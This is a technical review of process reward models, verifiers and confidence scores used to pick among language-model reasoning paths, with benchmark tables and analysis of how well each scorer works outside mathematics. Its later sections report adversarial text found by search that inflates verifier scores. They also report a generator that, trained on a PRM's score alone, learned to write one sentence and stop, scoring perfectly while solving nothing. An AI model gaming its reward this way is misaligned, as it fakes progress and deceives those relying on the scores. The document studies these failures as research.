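Even a PRM that rarely makes mistakes can reject most long correct paths. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of each other, and a path passes only if the PRM flags none of its steps. A fully correct path with $n$ steps then passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass})=0.98^n.$$

If every step scores 0.98, the product of the scores is 0.82 for 10 steps and 0.36 for 50. The minimum rule has the same weakness in a milder form, because a longer path has more chances to contain one mistakenly low score. Both rules therefore favour short paths in best-of-N. Lee and colleagues also found that PRMs were weak on long paths in tests across 14 domains.

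A false-alarm rate of 2% per step is realistic for short solutions. GPRM's 14-billion-parameter version accepted 93.4% of the correct GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, which average 5.1 steps, and 78.3% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4. If false alarms are independent across steps, these figures correspond to rates of about 1.3% and 3.3% per step. At those rates, the model would accept between 19% and 51% of correct 50-step paths.

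False alarms are unlikely to be independent, though. A PRM may flag several steps of the same path because they all use a notation or method that is rare in its training data. Multiplying the per-step pass rates then no longer gives the share of paths that pass. If false alarms always occurred together, 2% of paths would have every step flagged and the other 98% would pass at any length. If no path contained more than one false alarm, 80% would pass at 10 steps and none at 50.

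In a less extreme case, a PRM flags 0.5% of correct steps in half of the paths and 3.5% in the other half. The average is still 2%, but 47% of correct 50-step paths pass instead of 36%.

Clustered false alarms can still be worse for selection if they affect every path for the same problem. Suppose a generator writes eight correct paths of 50 steps, each with a 36% chance of passing. If false alarms are independent across paths, the chance that at least one path passes is $1-0.64^8$, or about 97%. If all eight use the same unfamiliar method and therefore pass or fail together, the chance stays at 36%, however many such paths are sampled.

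## Using the scores outside mathematics

Most open PRMs learned from step labels on mathematics problems, and in most other subjects they barely improve on majority voting. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, measured this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 paths per question, and each path's vote counted in proportion to its lowest step score. The table shows the gain over a plain majority vote in percentage points. VersaPRM is their own PRM, trained on all 14 subjects:

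| PRM | Mathematics | Chemistry, physics, engineering, computer science | Nine other subjects | Law alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | +1.73 | +0.73 | +0.45 | +1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | +4.80 | +1.55 | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on PRM800K | +3.00 | +1.52 | +0.86 | +0.97 |
| VersaPRM | +6.47 | +4.47 | +3.31 | +7.93 |
| *Accuracy of majority voting* | *62.40%* | *56.75%* | *56.69%* | *35.93%* |

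The mathematics PRMs kept some of their advantage in physics and chemistry, where solutions contain a lot of calculation, but lost nearly all of it in history and psychology. With best-of-N, they did no better than a plain vote in either group of subjects.

Formal logic is an exception. In Chi and Wang's best-of-8 tests, a publicly released scorer adapted to mathematics raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B's paths from 0.567 to 0.610, and their own PRM, trained on logic, raised it to 0.615. In logic, as in mathematics, each step follows from earlier ones by an explicit rule.

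### What changes in another field

A reader can usually check a line of algebra against the line above it, but a step in a medical argument may depend on facts about the patient or on knowledge that appears nowhere in the path. The mistake may also be something the generator left out, which is hard for a PRM to catch because it scores only the steps that are written. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) list 14 kinds of clinical error, including a skipped safety check and a list of possible diagnoses that is too short. They trained a PRM on 6,870 questions from their benchmark, and it still missed nearly half of the errors involving a missing prerequisite and about a third of those involving a missing safety check. PRMs trained on mathematics missed most clinical errors of all kinds.

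Planning has a different difficulty, because an action can be perfectly legal and still make the goal unreachable. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, therefore give each action one of five labels:

| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Legal, but the goal is now out of reach | 0.25 |
| Legal, but the planner must return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
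| Legal, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

A PRM that has only learned to spot invalid steps would give all but the first a high score. This may partly explain why a PRM that was fairly good at finding wrong steps chose worse plans than random selection did in Ni and colleagues' trip-planning test.

Many fields also lack answers that a program can check, which are needed for labels from sampled continuations and for the usual ORM labels. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that medical outcomes arrive late and have several causes, that financial returns take time, and that laboratory tests are expensive. A correct answer in these fields is also weaker evidence that the path is sound. In one *MedPRMBench* example, the path includes a made-up blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis.

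Developers often ask a language model to label the steps in a reasoning path. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct look for the first bad step in each path, with the right answer in its prompt. They checked 90 paths by hand and estimated that about 75% had correct labels. They put the figure for the human labels in PRM800K at around 80%, so the difference may be modest. When they removed both the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, the model's agreement with the human check fell from 83% to 7% on the paths it had originally accepted. The test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, but it suggests that this kind of labelling would be much less reliable for questions with no known answer.

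### Four verifiers in 14 subjects

If step labels are this uncertain, a verifier trained only on final answers might do just as well. Lee and colleagues tested this in a study first released in October 2025, comparing discriminative and generative versions of both the ORM and the PRM. The generative ORM writes out a check of the path and ends with a single verdict on the answer. The generative PRM stops at the first step it labels wrong and then gives an overall verdict. For the discriminative PRM, they used the lowest step score as the path's score.

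All four started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and learned from the MMLU-Pro paths that Zeng and colleagues had labelled. The two generative verifiers averaged ten written checks per path. These are the best-of-16 results for five generators, averaged over five training runs:

| Way of choosing | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.1-70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
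| Majority voting | 48.4% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Discriminative ORM | 61.1% | 68.0% | 64.9% | 61.9% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| Discriminative PRM | 60.3% | 68.0% | 64.9% | 61.3% | 72.6% | 65.4% |
| Generative ORM | 65.3% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 64.6% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Generative PRM | 59.7% | 67.4% | 64.3% | 62.2% | 73.8% | 65.5% |

The two discriminative verifiers score within a point of each other for every generator, so step labels brought no visible benefit. The generative ORM scores highest in every column, by two to five points, and Lee and colleagues found no subject in which it did notably worse than the others.

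They describe the generative PRM as uncompetitive. With 16 paths, this is true only relative to the generative ORM, since the generative PRM's average matched those of the discriminative verifiers. With four paths, it was the worst of the four verifiers for every generator. It averaged 60.9%, compared with 62.1% for the discriminative PRM, 62.5% for the discriminative ORM and 64.2% for the generative ORM.

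The ranking was different in mathematics. When Lee and colleagues trained smaller versions of their models on PRM800K, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and both generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones. The team's training method alone therefore does not explain why step scores were weak in the 14 subjects.

At least one of the 16 paths was right for 83.5% of the questions on average, well above the accuracy of even the generative ORM. The real room for improvement is probably smaller than that gap, because some of the right paths are probably lucky guesses that no scorer could identify from their reasoning. Many MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and 16 random guesses among ten options include the right one 81% of the time.

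Lee and colleagues also applied the verifiers, without retraining, to other question sets. The generative ORM was again the best on GPQA-Diamond. Both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones on medical questions from MedQA and legal questions from LEXam. This result is based on paths from only two generators, because the others did worse than random guessing on those questions.

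The amount of training data also matters. When Lee and colleagues trained each verifier on one subject at a time, the discriminative verifiers got much worse, while the generative ones got only slightly worse and sometimes improved. A team with a few hundred labelled questions in its own field therefore has a reason to prefer a generative verifier. However, the generative ORM took more than 100 times as long per path as a discriminative verifier.

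### Long paths and noisy labels as explanations

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the results, and the first is that errors in step scores add up over a long path. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct if all earlier steps were, and let $\hat u_t$ be the PRM's estimate. If the path score is the product of the estimates, its logarithm is wrong by

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log\hat u_t-\log u_t\big).$$

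They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a lower limit on the average variance of the error per step. The term $2k\rho$ allows for errors within $k$ steps of each other that partly cancel out. Suppose the errors are independent, average out to zero and have a variance of 0.04. The path score is then typically off by a factor of 1.9 after ten steps and 3.5 after forty.

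For ORMs, the paper proves a limit on the error that does not depend on path length. But the proof assumes that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed value at any path length, which is most of what it is meant to prove. The theory also uses the product of the step scores, while the main experiments used the minimum. The theory gives a good reason to expect PRMs to have trouble with long paths, but only experiments can show whether ORMs avoid it.

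The experiments partly support the explanation. Both PRMs became clearly worse than the ORMs at judging final answers as the number of steps grew. Lee and colleagues also compared the average path length in each subject with each verifier's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM but practically zero (−0.06) for the discriminative PRM.

Lee and colleagues also looked at the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. PRMs did badly at predicting that these answers were right. Larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones, while larger ORMs did better. Lee and colleagues treat these solutions as recoveries from a mistake, but some may have reached the right answer by luck, and a PRM that rejects such a solution is correct about the reasoning. To check that the ORMs had not just memorised the answers, the researchers replaced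 the earlier steps with steps from other paths. The ORMs' accuracy fell sharply, so they do use the reasoning.

The second explanation is label noise. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM got much worse, but the generative PRM held up well. For the generative PRM, they blame a side effect of noisy labels. The filter discards written checks that disagree with the labels, and it removes a larger share of long paths because they have more steps to disagree on. The generative PRM therefore learned mostly from short paths. The filter kept 28% of the candidate checks for the generative PRM and 51% for the generative ORM, and in engineering it kept 13.5% and 37%. The generative PRM also learned from fewer examples, about 94,000 compared with 172,000, which could explain some of its deficit even if judging individual steps played no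 part.

Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the data, which replaced about 60% of the step labels. In the best-of-16 test with Llama-3.1-8B, the discriminative PRM rose from 65.6% to 66.6% and the generative PRM from 64.3% to 64.8%, leaving both more than three points behind the generative ORM. A looser filter had a similarly small effect. These results suggest that label noise is not the main cause of the gap, although the new labels also came from a language model and may have contained new mistakes.

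Expert labels made more difference in medicine. Zheng, Wang and colleagues had 86 physicians review their data, and compared PRMs trained with and without the review. With the review, the PRM caught 6.6 percentage points more of the wrong steps, and its false alarms on sound paths fell from 5.6% to 2.1%. They measured error detection rather than the choice between paths, so the gain may not carry over to best-of-N.

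### Two ways to repair a PRM

The simplest fix is to train the PRM on more subjects. Zeng and colleagues made VersaPRM by further training a Llama model, already trained on PRM800K, on 84,098 labelled paths from all 14 subjects. To test whether the variety of subjects mattered or only familiarity with the question format, they trained one PRM on the mathematics paths alone and another on a random sample of the same size from every subject. The PRM trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics.

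VersaPRM's gains in the table above come from favourable conditions. The training and test questions are different, but they come from the same benchmark and subjects, and the same generator wrote all the paths. The results therefore show what a developer can gain by collecting labels in the target field, but they are weaker evidence of how VersaPRM would do in a field it was not trained on. In a small test on law with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, VersaPRM improved slightly on majority voting.

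*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to make the PRM depend less on subject knowledge. The PRM is given only the question, the previous step and the current step, rather than the whole path so far, and learns to judge whether the current step follows sensibly from the previous one. It is trained on the same paths as VersaPRM, relabelled by GPT-4o-mini. The new labels are much stricter and mark an error in 25% of the paths that had no errors under the old labels.

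In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, ContextPRM beat a plain vote by 6.5 points with weighted voting and by 6.3 with best-of-N. The ContextPRM paper gives VersaPRM's gain in weighted voting as 2.2 points, but Zeng and colleagues report 3.3 with 16 paths, so ContextPRM's lead may be closer to three points than four. In mathematics, ContextPRM scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM. Outside mathematics, the new labels alone added 0.8 points to VersaPRM's result and the shorter input alone added 1.1, but together they added 4.3.

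In one example, the question is which vitamin the body needs for beta-oxidation, a stage of fat metabolism, and the right answer is riboflavin. The reasoning path contains the false claim that biotin is crucial for the process, followed by the conclusion that biotin is therefore essential, and ends with biotin as the answer. ContextPRM gives the false claim 0.01 and the conclusion 1.00, because the conclusion follows from the claim. VersaPRM gives both steps at least 0.98. Under the minimum rule, ContextPRM rejects the path and VersaPRM accepts it.

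However, the mistake in this example is factual, not logical. Factual errors still count as bad steps under the labelling instructions, so better fact-checking may account for some of the gain that the paper attributes to coherence. A PRM that is given only two steps at a time also cannot detect when a step contradicts something much earlier in the path.

Developers can avoid uncertain labels in fields with exact rules. Pisano and Navigli used planning software to label about a million actions in 11 kinds of puzzle and logistics problem, with no human or language model judging the steps. They report that adding this data to PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data improved PRMs most on tasks outside mathematics. But the method works only in fields whose rules a program can represent completely, which excludes most of law and medicine.

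### Confidence can be computed anywhere, but is it informative?

A confidence score needs no step labels, so a developer can calculate it for a contract as easily as for an equation. But the better contract won't necessarily get the higher score. The evidence varies by field. In tests by Ni and colleagues, for example, confidence beat most PRMs on school science questions.

The scores show some promise for code. Kang and colleagues found that choosing programs by self-certainty beat greedy decoding by about three points, although they did not compare it with a PRM on that task. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) uses a trained scorer that reads the generator's attention signals. It ranked 75.6% of pairs correctly in code generation, where chance is 50%, compared with 91.9% in a separate test with Qwen3.5-2B. The scorer needed training on code first, so the result shows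 that the generator contains useful information, but does not show that an untrained confidence score can extract it. If a developer has good tests for a program, running them will usually be more informative than either kind of score.

Questions about images are less encouraging. On the college-level questions of MMMU, where confidence did worse than a single path for two of three open models, Ahmadpour and colleagues also let Gemini 2 choose among the paths:

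| Way of choosing | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mulberry-8B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 42.4% | 35.7% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2 as verifier | 47.1% | 37.1% | 43.3% |

Judging from the percentages, the sample was probably about 210 questions, so the lead for each of the last two models is about three questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also much stronger than the three generators. It got 61.4% right when it answered the questions itself, so a developer with access to it would do better to ask it directly.

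Results were better on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images. Best-of-N raised accuracy over a single path by 2.4 to 5.7 points for the same three generators. It probably used model confidence to score the paths, since the team used no commercial verifier for these models on MathVista. Majority voting still beat best-of-N by 4.3 to 7.1 points.

Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that voting fails on purely perceptual tasks because every path starts from the same misreading of the image. Confidence has the same weakness, because a generator that has misread a chart can still have high confidence in reasoning based on the wrong number.

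Confidence would be most valuable for open-ended answers, which leave nothing to count in a vote, but this is where the evidence is thinnest. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, use a generator's probabilities to train it on medical and reading-comprehension questions with free-form answers. Part of their reward is

$$\log p(y^*\mid \text{question, reasoning}),$$

where $y^*$ is the reference answer. The probability of a known right answer is a sensible measure of how well the reasoning supports it. When choosing between paths, however, nobody knows the right answer, and a confidence score can only use the probability of whatever the generator wrote. The success of this training method is therefore not evidence that confidence can select good answers.

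Zhong and colleagues also had to correct for phrases that are probable after almost any reasoning. For most steps, they measure how much more probable the rest of a reference solution is given the reasoning so far than when that reasoning is masked. An ordinary confidence score lacks this correction, so a vague answer full of stock phrases may score higher than a specific one.

Model confidence can also be misleadingly low when an answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a generator assigns a probability of 0.5 to "heart attack" and 0.5 to "myocardial infarction", which are the same diagnosis. Each phrase has a log-probability of −0.69. A wrong diagnosis with only one common name and a probability of 0.8 has a log-probability of −0.22, so it looks more certain. This matters less in mathematics, because most answers are numbers with one or two standard forms.

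### What to check before moving a score

Before using a PRM in a new field, a developer should read a few dozen reasoning paths and note where the mistakes are. If most are false statements, a PRM trained in that field may be able to detect them. If most are omissions, a verifier that judges the whole answer is a better starting point. The developer should also check that the paths are not much longer than those in the PRM's training data.

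The next step is to measure how often experts agree with each other, and then how often the automatic labels agree with the experts. In a blind check of about 5,800 steps from altered paths in *MedPRMBench*, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.7% of the labels. If experts agree much less often than this, a PRM's accuracy is hard to measure. The comparison between automatic and expert labels should include sound paths as well as flawed ones, because a labeller that marks almost everything as wrong will still catch most of the real errors.

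To test a confidence score outside mathematics, a developer needs a small set of questions, each with several reasoning paths that experts have judged good or bad. The developer can then check whether good paths score higher than bad ones for the same question, and whether the score mostly depends on a path's length or stock wording.

Both kinds of score need to be tested separately in each subject. VersaPRM's gain averaged 3.3 points across the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, but it was 7.9 points in law and 1.5 in history. The test had 150 history questions, so 1.5 points is about two questions, which is too few to show that the PRM helps in history.

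## When a wrong path gets a high score

Every scorer gives some wrong paths high scores. The harm this does depends on how strongly the selection procedure favors high scores, because a path can rank first either because it is good or because it is overrated. PRMs and confidence scores tend to overrate different kinds of paths.

### Why more paths can lower accuracy

The highest of many imperfect scores is increasingly likely to be a scoring error. An invented example shows this effect, called selection pressure. Half of a generator's paths are right, and a PRM gives each of them 0.80. Another 48% are wrong and get 0.30. The remaining 2% are wrong in a way that the PRM misses, and they get 0.95. Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the sample contains at least one right path and none of the overrated ones, which has a probability of $0.98^N-0.48^N$:

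| Paths | At least one right path | At least one overrated path | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 8% | 87% |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 28% | 72% |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 27% |

Accuracy peaks at five paths and then falls, even though this PRM scores the right path higher in 96% of right–wrong pairs. Its AUROC is therefore 0.96, which doesn't reveal the drop. Majority voting would keep improving with more paths, as long as the wrong paths reached different answers.

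If a verifier only accepts or rejects paths, accuracy levels off instead of falling. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the limit as

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the share of paths that are right, $\alpha$ the share of wrong paths that the verifier accepts, and $\beta$ the share of right paths that it rejects. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.2$, the limit is 64% on a problem where 10% of the paths are right, but only 14% where 1% are. The same verifier is therefore much less useful on hard problems, however many paths a developer samples.

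For scores that follow bell curves, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that accuracy first rises and then falls if right paths have the higher average but wrong paths have the wider spread. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly $e^{g^2/2}$ paths, where

$$g=\frac{m_{\text{right}}-m_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{right}}}.$$

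Here $m$ is the mean of each group's scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose right paths average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and wrong paths average 0.50. The crossover comes at about seven paths if the wrong paths' standard deviation is 0.15, and at about 3,000 if it is 0.10. A few extreme scores can therefore affect which path is chosen more than the averages do.

Choosing the highest-scoring path also tends to select an overestimated score. If 16 equally good paths have random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is about 0.18 too high on average. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, best-of-N selection makes models' reports of their own confidence less well calibrated even when the verifier has no noise.

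*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common trend in which best-of-N performance with a reward model rises with N and then falls. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared guided search with ordinary repeated sampling. PRM-guided search was more than 20% ahead with one sample, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew. Search guided by a model trained on outcomes fell behind at four samples and was about 20% behind at 32. The decline was worse on harder problems.

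Confidence scores are subject to the same selection pressure. In the LiveBench-Math test by Kang and colleagues, sampling more paths lowered accuracy with perplexity but not with self-certainty, so the formula affects how soon that pressure lowers accuracy.

One remedy is to combine several reward models, since a wrong path that one scores too highly may get lower scores from the others. *From Curiosity to Caution* points out that this is often impractical because organisations typically train only one reward model per domain. It proposes pessimism instead, which means lowering a score where the reward model is likely to be unreliable, without retraining the model.

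### What PRMs notice and what they miss

The harm from selection pressure depends on which wrong paths a PRM overrates. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, investigated this by altering solutions from ProcessBench. Some alterations changed only the wording, and others broke the link between the question and the reasoning. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

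| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier steps | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs gave similar scores when a solution was reworded, as a user would want, but they did not reliably lower their scores when the logic was broken. The Qwen PRM usually gave a much lower score to a solution with an unsupported assumption, but many such solutions kept their high scores. The paper's main text says the Skywork PRM is better at detecting an unrelated question, but Qwen does better on the paper's averages.

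Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that PRMs detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning is too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. Some of the added assumptions may have been harmless. In the paper's example, the added assumption is that two numbers are greater than 20, which doesn't necessarily make the later steps wrong. The small effect of removing the question is more worrying, because it suggests that the Qwen PRM mostly measures whether a solution is internally consistent. A path that starts from a misreading of the question but is otherwise correct could therefore score well.

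The team also used an automated search to find text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. Adding this text raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average score for eight solutions not used in the search from 0.31 to 0.92. The largest rise was 0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and 0.02 for the Qwen PRM. These figures are a worst case, because a generator is unlikely to write such text by chance.

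Training a generator to maximise a PRM's score optimises against the PRM much more strongly than best-of-N does. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on AIME 2024 problems with the PRM's score as its only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to write one introductory sentence and stop. That sentence made no mathematical claim, so it contained no error for the PRM to penalise.

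The Skywork result was partly due to style. On AIME 2025 problems, the average score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.64 after it. When the researchers reworded the trained generator's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. Rewording barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions, which suggests that the generator had learned phrasing that this PRM scores especially highly.

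The test was hard on the PRMs because such a small generator solves almost no AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. It shows what can happen under strong optimization pressure but doesn't measure how often best-of-N fails. The empty solutions also point to a risk in ordinary selection, because under the minimum rule a path that stops before making any claim can outscore a complete solution with one doubtful step.

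### Five PRMs with different weaknesses

Even changes that leave the reasoning valid can move a PRM's score. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested this on 4,687 solutions to problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench, a set of problems for testing PRMs. They added redundant steps, changed the order of steps that did not depend on each other, or added expressions of confidence. The table shows the share of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth:

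| PRM | Correlation with correctness, before changes | Redundant steps | New order | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 0.381 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

The Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs were most sensitive to redundant steps, while the *Math-Shepherd* and Skywork PRMs were most sensitive to order. The Qwen PRM's scores correlated most strongly with correctness on unaltered solutions, but it also had the highest share of raised scores in any test. RLHFlow's scores hardly rose, but they contained little information about correctness to begin with.

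Redundant steps can raise a path's score through simple arithmetic. If a path has $k$ steps with a mean score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with a mean of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ changes the path's mean score by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r).$$

If a path has five steps that average 0.60, adding five restatements that average 0.95 raises its mean score to 0.775, although the argument is no better. The minimum rule, which scores a path by its lowest-scoring step, prevents this if the original steps keep their scores.

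A higher score affects selection only if it changes the ranking of the paths, so Shihab and colleagues also measured how much each change weakened the correlation between score and correctness. Reordering lowered the correlation by 0.152 for *Math-Shepherd* and 0.115 for Skywork. Redundant steps lowered it by 0.089 for Qwen, a fairly small drop given how many scores rose. Confident wording lowered it by at most 0.020.

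Some of the reordering effect may be justified. Three annotators checked 500 of the altered solutions and found that reordering had damaged the reasoning in 11.3% of cases. The researchers removed the damaged solutions they found, but others probably remained among the solutions the annotators hadn't read. The correlations also pool different problems, and half of the solutions contained deliberately inserted errors, which are often easier to detect than natural ones.

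None of the three defences tested was reliable. Taking the lower of the PRM's score and a general language model's score separated altered from unaltered solutions with an AUROC of 0.72. Penalising length helped against redundant steps but not against reordering. Looking for unusually high scores caught almost none of the altered solutions, because they scored within the normal range.

### When a PRM overstates the chance of success

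A PRM can rank paths well and still give scores that are too high. This does no harm in best-of-N, but it does when a developer uses the scores to decide how many paths to sample. If each path is right with probability $p$, the number needed for a chance $C$ of at least one right path is

$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance, a problem with $p=0.9$ needs two paths and one with $p=0.3$ needs 13. If the PRM reports 0.9 when the truth is 0.3, the developer stops at two paths and has only a 51% chance of a right one.

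Park and colleagues found errors of this size when they compared scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the share of sampled continuations that reached the right answer. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the generator, the average gap was 0.11 on MATH-500 and 0.51 on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. The overestimates were generally larger on harder problems and, on MATH-500, for weaker generators.

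To correct the scores, they sampled continuations of partial solutions to 500 MATH training problems and retrained the PRM's output layer for each generator. The new layer gives several estimates of the chance of success, including a low one that the true chance should exceed nine times out of ten. The training loss for this estimate penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. On AIME, the average gap for the DeepSeek generator fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

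The low estimate then set the number of paths for each problem, up to 64, and the original PRM chose among them:

| Generator | MATH-500, 64 paths | MATH-500, adaptive | Paths used | AIME, 64 paths | AIME, adaptive | Paths used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

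On MATH-500, the method used about a quarter to a third of the paths, and accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points. On AIME, it used nearly as many paths as before, because the recalibrated PRM gave the hard problems low chances of success. The large changes in AIME accuracy may be mostly chance, since there are only 60 problems and the number of paths barely changed. Without recalibration, the PRM overestimated the chances of success so much that the method sampled only about one path per problem and lost almost all the benefit of best-of-N.

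Beam search was sometimes more accurate with less computation. With the DeepSeek generator on MATH-500, ordinary beam search scored 82.8%, while a version that adjusted the number of continuations scored 87.4% with 37% of the computation. One possible explanation is that the smaller search gave the PRM fewer wrong steps to overrate.

### PRMs that report their own uncertainty

A PRM score of 0.8 can be a well-supported estimate of an 80% chance of success, or it can be mostly a guess. Several newer methods are designed to distinguish these cases.

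For a generative PRM, the simplest approach is to sample several written checks and see whether they agree. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) call their version CoT Entropy. They had Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct check each step ten times and calculated the entropy of the combined verdict. The entropy is close to zero if all ten checks confidently accept a step, and about 0.61, near the maximum of 0.69, if seven accept it and three reject it. This measure can't reveal a mistake that all ten checks make, but on 1,152 steps from PRM800K it separated the verifier's correct verdicts from its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.521 for random values.

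BetaPRM, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, needs only one pass. For each step, it outputs an estimated chance of success $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is higher when the estimate is more reliable. The uncertainty is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For $\mu=0.8$, a concentration of 3 gives an uncertainty of 0.20, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.04. BetaPRM learns this uncertainty from the number of successful continuations out of 16. An ordinary PRM would treat 12 successes as an exact target of 0.75, while BetaPRM allows for the possibility that another 16 continuations would have produced 10 or 14 successes.

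Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images, using a selection rule that lowers a path's score for each highly uncertain step. With 16 paths per problem, BetaPRM beat an ordinary PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on which model they built the PRM from. They also used the uncertainty to stop sampling early or to restart a path from a doubtful step, which used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and slightly raised accuracy.

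Uncertainty about the PRM's own estimate is only part of the problem. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts:

$$r-q_{\text{now}}=(r-q_{\text{train}})+(q_{\text{train}}-q_{\text{now}}).$$

Here $r$ is the PRM's score, $q_{\text{train}}$ is the chance of success for the model that wrote the training continuations, and $q_{\text{now}}$ is the chance for the current generator. If a strong model wrote the continuations and a weak one now writes the paths, even a PRM that learned its labels perfectly will give scores that are too high.

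BayesianPRM has several output layers, each of which scores every step. A small network gives more weight to the layers likely to be reliable for that step, and a second adjustment shifts weight towards the lower scores. If two equally weighted layers give 0.9 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.70, and a moderate shift might lower it to 0.61. If both give 0.70, the score doesn't change. The adjustment can therefore change the ranking of paths by lowering the scores of those on which the layers disagree.

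The comparison below covers four sets of problems with images, with 16 paths per problem from InternVL3-8B:

| Way of choosing | Average calibration gap | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 54.3% |
| Ordinary PRM | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM was less well calibrated than the ordinary PRM but slightly better at choosing answers, so better selection does not require better calibration. The differences in accuracy are small, given that results for the same PRM on a single benchmark typically varied by about a point between training runs.

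### How confidence rewards a wrong path

Confidence scores are too high for paths whose text is easy to predict. Suppose a path has 100 tokens of reasoning with an average log-probability of −0.40, then repeats one sentence for 900 tokens at −0.01. Its average is −0.05, far better than the −0.30 of a normal finished solution, although it never reaches an answer. Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty is less affected by this problem than perplexity, but no average over tokens shows whether a path is complete. Software should therefore discard paths without a readable answer before it ranks the rest.

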